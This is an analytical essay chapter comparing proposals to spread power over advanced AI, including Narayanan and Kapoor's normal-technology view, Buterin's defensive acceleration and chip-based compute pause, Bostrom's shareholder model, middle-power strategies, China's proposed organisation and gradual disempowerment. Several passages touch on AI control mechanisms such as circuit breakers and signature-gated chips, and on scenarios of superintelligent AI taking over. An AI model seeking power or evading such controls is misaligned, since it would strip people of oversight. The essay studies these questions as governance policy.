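A standoff based on sabotage leaves power with the few states that can build superintelligence or wreck someone else's attempt. Other writers want to spread power much more widely, among companies, regulators, shareholders, ordinary users or smaller states. They reject a single centre for different reasons, and some accept more of the singleton argument than they appear to. One test of a proposal is whether it would still spread power if its supporters were ahead. A government that objects only to American leadership would probably lose interest in sharing power once it took the lead.

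### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of it.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines, and the gains took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to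 infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Companies can audit them, limit what they can access, and build in circuit breakers that halt them when something goes wrong.

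Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this argument to self-improving AI in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system, such as regulations, slow institutions and the need for real-world experiments, lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their position therefore depends more on rejecting the conversion premise than the takeoff premise, though they also reject a fast takeoff. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

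In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to that point. Their August 2026 essay, which *At a glance* lists among their most important, still has the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Its evidence came from two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026). AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. This supports the claim in the essay's title, though engineering is a large part of AI research.

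Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which is a serious gap for the singleton debate. They don't expect countries to race into careless uses of AI, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They note that governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, however, think AI will be like the weapons. The essay responds well to the idea that one country could quickly outgrow all the others, but it barely addresses whether one country could disarm the rest.

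"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends building resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from shocks. It advises governments to fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, help defenders use AI, and have several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because any flaw in a widely used model would then affect everyone who relied on it. In the 2000s, for example, worms spread quickly across the world because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

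"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that defence against superintelligence would mean "concentrating power and exercising central control over AI technology". But it considers superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and it is much more concerned about people using AI for terrorism, repression or profit at others' expense. Because this view could be wrong, the paper advises governments to promote competition and open models cautiously and to be ready to change course. Changing course would be hard, however, because nobody can recall an open model, whereas a government can release a restricted one later.

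They object partly on moral grounds. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, and estimates of the risk from superintelligence differ by orders of magnitude. They also doubt that restrictions would work for long, because knowledge of how to train models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. This practical argument is stronger against permanent control than against a temporary delay, which could give defenders time to prepare.

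*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. It accepts that the policy conclusions of the work it responds to may be correct anyway, but it also argues that the United States and the West must keep control of AI's direction. Someone who accepts the advice on resilience can therefore still want Western leadership if they expect AI to be decisive.

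Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would spread power no matter who leads. They list who could control AI, from the most centralised level to the least: governments, model developers, application developers, organisations that use AI, and individual users. They usually want control at the least centralised level possible, which would limit American companies and agencies as much as foreign ones.

### Defensive acceleration

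Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, thinks AI could be extremely dangerous. His essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023) proposes "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He argues that where technology makes defence easier than attack, people can live safely without a powerful ruler to protect them. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a loose federation survive among much larger neighbours.

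He would therefore speed up defensive technologies in particular. He suggests better air filters, vaccines and a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs to protect against pandemics. He wants software that is mathematically proven to be free of certain faults to protect against hackers. He likes systems such as Community Notes to counter misinformation on the social network X, because it publishes a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

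Buterin's proposal denies the need premise. In the vulnerable-world argument, somebody has to stop people from using the most dangerous inventions, whereas Buterin wants to limit the damage those inventions can do. In each of nine online polls of his followers, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. His followers are hardly typical of the public, but the result shows that some people who are keen on technology would accept a delay to avoid a monopoly.

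Buterin doesn't think competition among many AI systems is enough, because one of them might pull ahead. In "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025), he considered what to do if AGI were only about three years away. He would first make the people who use, deploy and develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at the critical moment.

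His mechanism is a chip in every large AI computer that lets the computer run only if three international bodies sign a permission each week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every computer, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's machines running while switching off another's. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 12 days on 100,000 H100 chips. It would take about four months with 90 per cent of the chips off, and about three years with 99 per cent off.

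In an emergency, Buterin would accept a single point of decision that could stop AI but not use it. Anyone who captured the three bodies could halt the world's AI but would gain no superintelligence to rule with, so his plan is safer than MacAskill's project in that respect. A chip that checks a signature is also simpler than one that reports what it is computing. But every major chipmaker would have to build in the signature check, chips already in use would lack it, and a country could try to remove it. Buterin's emergency plan therefore needs much of the international agreement that his plan for ordinary times avoids.

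### Shares in AGI companies

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that people all over the world be able to own part of the companies that build AGI. When the forum LessWrong republished the paper that August, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he didn't have a very high level of conviction in it. He wanted to describe it fully so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

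In his most detailed example, one American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares to individuals, pension funds and governments everywhere. America's rivals could buy them too, with a cap of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The company would obey American law, so the American government could ban an unsafe product or stop the development of stronger models until they met its standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

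Bostrom knows that a government might break these promises once the company was immensely valuable. He relies partly on the long experience courts and companies have with property rights, and partly on the self-interest of powerful shareholders, who would lose money if the government seized the company. The company could also put some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad. Several countries could each hold a cryptographic key for signing the messages that keep the data centres running, and two thirds of those countries could halt the work by withholding their messages.

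Bostrom's proposal allows votes to be divided differently from profits. His example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and anyone could buy the one-vote shares. If 90 per cent of the shares had one vote, 9 per cent had ten and 1 per cent had a thousand, the holders of that 1 per cent would have about 85 per cent of the votes, so a few people could control a company with millions of owners around the world. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread. But he suggests that the class with the most votes could go to founders and other key parties, and that Washington could use the right to buy it as a bargaining chip.

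Bostrom defends the model's fairness with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans, 4.2 per cent of humanity, had equal stakes in a national AGI project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is slightly less unequal. The comparison is a fair criticism of a national project, but both figures are extremely high. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest.

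The table sets out his comparison with the three models that others have proposed.

| Model | Owners | What Bostrom likes less | What it may do better than open investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The American government | Leaves out nearly 96 per cent of people and may concentrate power in the security services | Bostrom names no clear advantage |
| CERN | Member governments | Hard to keep secrets with staff from many countries, and perhaps slow | Great powers might be more willing to give up their own projects for it |
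| Intelsat | Governments, roughly in proportion to their contributions | Needs a treaty and a great deal of public money | More official legitimacy, and no American tax on other members' profits |

None of the four models would by itself stop anyone from building a rival project. Intelsat, for example, did not stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from setting up their own satellite network, Intersputnik. Forethought also wants a treaty to create a monopoly, because MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of an international project comes from the monopoly. Bostrom doubts that the United States and China will soon agree to such a treaty and prefers a model that can start immediately.

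Bostrom introduced the concept of the singleton, but his paper doesn't discuss it, so any comparison between his proposal and a singleton is an interpretation. The paper gives little support to the view that he has changed his mind. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If one is better, he says, the American government could license only the chosen company, waive competition law so that it could buy its rivals, restrict the others' supply of chips, and press foreign governments to ban competing projects. The chosen company would then have a monopoly on AGI development, with ownership spread among very many shareholders.

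Bostrom's 2005 definition already allowed a singleton to take almost any form and left open who would be in charge. The new proposal is consistent with this, since it changes who gets a share of the result without settling whether there will be a single centre of power. It mainly changes the trust and path premises. Bostrom would spread ownership, rather than choose a trustworthy ruler, so that many people have a reason to resist a seizure of power. He hopes that rivals with shares will be less inclined to race or use sabotage. He intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence.

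In principle, any capable country could host an AGI company under this model, not only the United States. In the American version, the government would keep most of its power and could still regulate the company, be its biggest customer and decide what it could export. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has shown that a government can hurt a company badly without taking any shares. Anthropic's sale of shares on the stock market in November moved the industry a little closer to Bostrom's model but did nothing to prevent another such dispute.

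### What middle powers can get

Most countries have no company at the AI frontier. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that such countries will by default get all the risks of AI and few of its benefits. He wants them to make themselves useful to the AI industry. For example, European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at making robots, and any medicines AI designs will still need testing and manufacturing.

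Leicht's main proposal is "compute for access". A country would let an American company build a large data centre quickly, and in return the company would guarantee the country's customers its models on the same terms as Americans. He thinks an offer of a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years could win such a deal. He prefers agreements with companies because Washington can use a government deal to press a country on other issues. After Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States, American negotiators brought food standards into the talks. A company that depended on its British data centre would have a reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf.

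The guarantee would protect foreign customers from being treated worse than Americans, but they could still lose access when Americans did, as happened when an export-control order froze access to Anthropic's most powerful models. To use models that the US government restricted to selected users, foreign firms would also have to meet its security standards, probably including limits on their links with China.

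A country that wanted certainty would need its own frontier model. Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers could build one for about $500 billion over four years. Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford this together, but he doubts any finance ministry would agree to pay for it now. The project would have no obvious customers, would depend on American infrastructure, and could collapse if Washington pressured its members.

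He sees less point in a cheaper model a few months behind the frontier. If the danger is that America will use a short exclusive lead to build a lasting advantage, a model that arrives four months later doesn't remove that danger. And if the project published its models openly, American companies would lose customers, so Washington would probably oppose the project too.

Leicht wants middle powers to become indispensable members of an alliance led by the United States, which fits Amodei's coalition quite well. His proposal is pluralist only in that its members would all depend on one another. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, went further at Davos in January 2026, arguing that middle powers should act together and, on AI, avoid having to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Leicht's estimate indicates how much an alternative might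 cost.

### China's world organisation

China presents its proposals as a defence of every country's right to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, which plainly meant American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The action plan that the government published with the proposal gave the United Nations a leading role. China also promised to help developing countries build their own AI.

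An organisation like this could address a weakness in Amodei's coalition, which would let most of the world join only after others had written the rules. But when Li announced the organisation, he said little about how members would vote or whether it could inspect anyone. The plan gave it no power to stop China, or any other member, from building what it liked. It would give countries a voice and perhaps some technology, but do nothing about the dangers behind the need premise.

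On Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking, China's proposal spreads control only at the top level, among governments. At home, the Chinese government censors AI services and requires companies to register them before offering them to the public. China objects to trusting the United States with supreme power but hasn't offered limits on its own power if it takes the lead, which suggests that it is more opposed to American leadership than committed to pluralism.

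Chinese companies may have spread power further than Chinese diplomacy has, by letting anyone download models such as Kimi K3. But a company that is behind has a commercial reason to give its models away, because it wants users and can't charge as much as the leader. Nobody knows whether Chinese companies would keep doing so if they led, or whether Beijing would let them.

### When attack is easier than defence

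All these proposals leave many actors with access to advanced AI, which could be disastrous if it helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose attackers make *n* attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, and each has a chance *q* of getting past the defences. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 100 attempts a year, that chance is about 63 per cent if defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, and about 10 per cent if they stop 99.9 per cent. But if wider access to AI raises the number of attempts to 1,000, the chance is about 63 per cent even with the better defences. To keep the risk from rising when attempts increase tenfold, defences therefore have to cut the share that get through to about a tenth.

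Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI helps defenders too, because they can search their own systems for faults before attackers do. Google, for example, has added language models to tools that look for security problems in open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting AI would mainly take it away from defenders, since determined attackers could train their own models. On cybersecurity, they say restrictions would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changes.

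Their reply is less convincing for biological weapons. They say AI adds to this danger only in the way the internet did, and that existing defences, such as controls on dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. But AI, unlike a web page, can look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong. Buterin's air filters and ultraviolet lamps are a better answer, because they work against any airborne germ, including natural ones, and don't require anyone to identify the attacker. However, someone has to install them in millions of buildings.

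Timing matters as much as the balance between attack and defence. Leicht says that if an open model were four months behind the frontier, defenders would have four months to prepare before every terrorist had today's most dangerous capabilities. A software company might fix its products in that time, but a hospital might not have installed the fixes. Defenders could have more time if they got the strongest models first, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, and at present a few American companies and the US government decide that.

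If some technology gave attackers an advantage that no defence could match, none of these positions would fully address the threat. Buterin's pause comes closest, but it would last only one or two years. A singleton would also be risky, because the one body controlling the technology could misuse it or have it stolen.

### Competition that nobody controls

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could lose influence over society without an attacker, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a machine that seeks power. They say economies, cultures and governments have mostly served people's interests, partly because these institutions couldn't work without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, those institutions will have less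 reason to serve people's interests.

Competition drives the process. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that protects human jobs may fall behind its neighbours. The effects also reinforce one another. If AI produces most of a country's wealth, its owners can pay for more political influence, and the government can collect most of its taxes from a few companies. The paper compares this to states that depend on oil revenue, which often neglect their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. This could happen without anyone choosing it, and by the time people noticed, they might have too little influence left to reverse it.

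This objection applies to arrangements with many competing centres. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI will be too unreliable to make business sense, and that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and his co-authors could accept that every company controls its own AI perfectly and still object, because the harm would come from how companies used it in competition with one another, much as fishing boats can together empty the sea even when each captain controls his own boat.

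Owning shares in AI companies, as Bostrom proposes, would help with one part of the problem. People whose work nobody needs would still have an income, and votes if their shares carried them. But the people who depend most on their wages often have the least to invest, so the income would go mainly to those who need it less. Regulation could slow competition within one country, but rival countries would still compete with one another.

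In his 2005 paper, Bostrom listed this kind of pressure, competition that leads humanity to a dreadful outcome, among the problems a singleton could solve, but a singleton wouldn't necessarily solve it. A world government that no longer needed its citizens' work, taxes or military service would have little reason to listen to them either, and they would have no other country to move to. Whether there are many powers or one, people would need some way to keep influence that doesn't depend on being useful.

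### A plural start and a single winner

Even if AI begins with many owners, one of them might outgrow the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't plan for this, because they don't expect a takeoff that would let it happen. They think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. In that case, a world that had followed their advice would have few institutions ready to stop the dominant owner.

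Buterin thinks people who fear a single winner underestimate everyone else. In July 2025 he replied to "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligent AI takes over the world. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If AI that powerful exists, he argued, other people should also have strong AI that they could use to protect their computers, bodies and information. This is a fair criticism, but its strength depends on how far the others are behind. A follower six months behind a leader whose progress is accelerating may have AI that is many times weaker, and may not have had time to build the defences that AI makes possible.

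Bostrom suggests that investors who worry about a single winner could buy shares in every company that might win. This would protect them as long as the winner honored their shares. If the winning company had a decisive strategic advantage, no court could make it pay a dividend, and if the American government had taken it over, shareholders would depend on the government to honor their shares.

He also mentions a more hopeful possibility for people who own nothing. If the rewards of AI were literally astronomical, one investor might end up with 1,000 galaxies and could give everyone alive about ten solar systems by donating 0.1 per cent of them. Bostrom warns that the assumptions behind this may not hold. Even if they did, everyone else would depend on the winner's generosity for their share.
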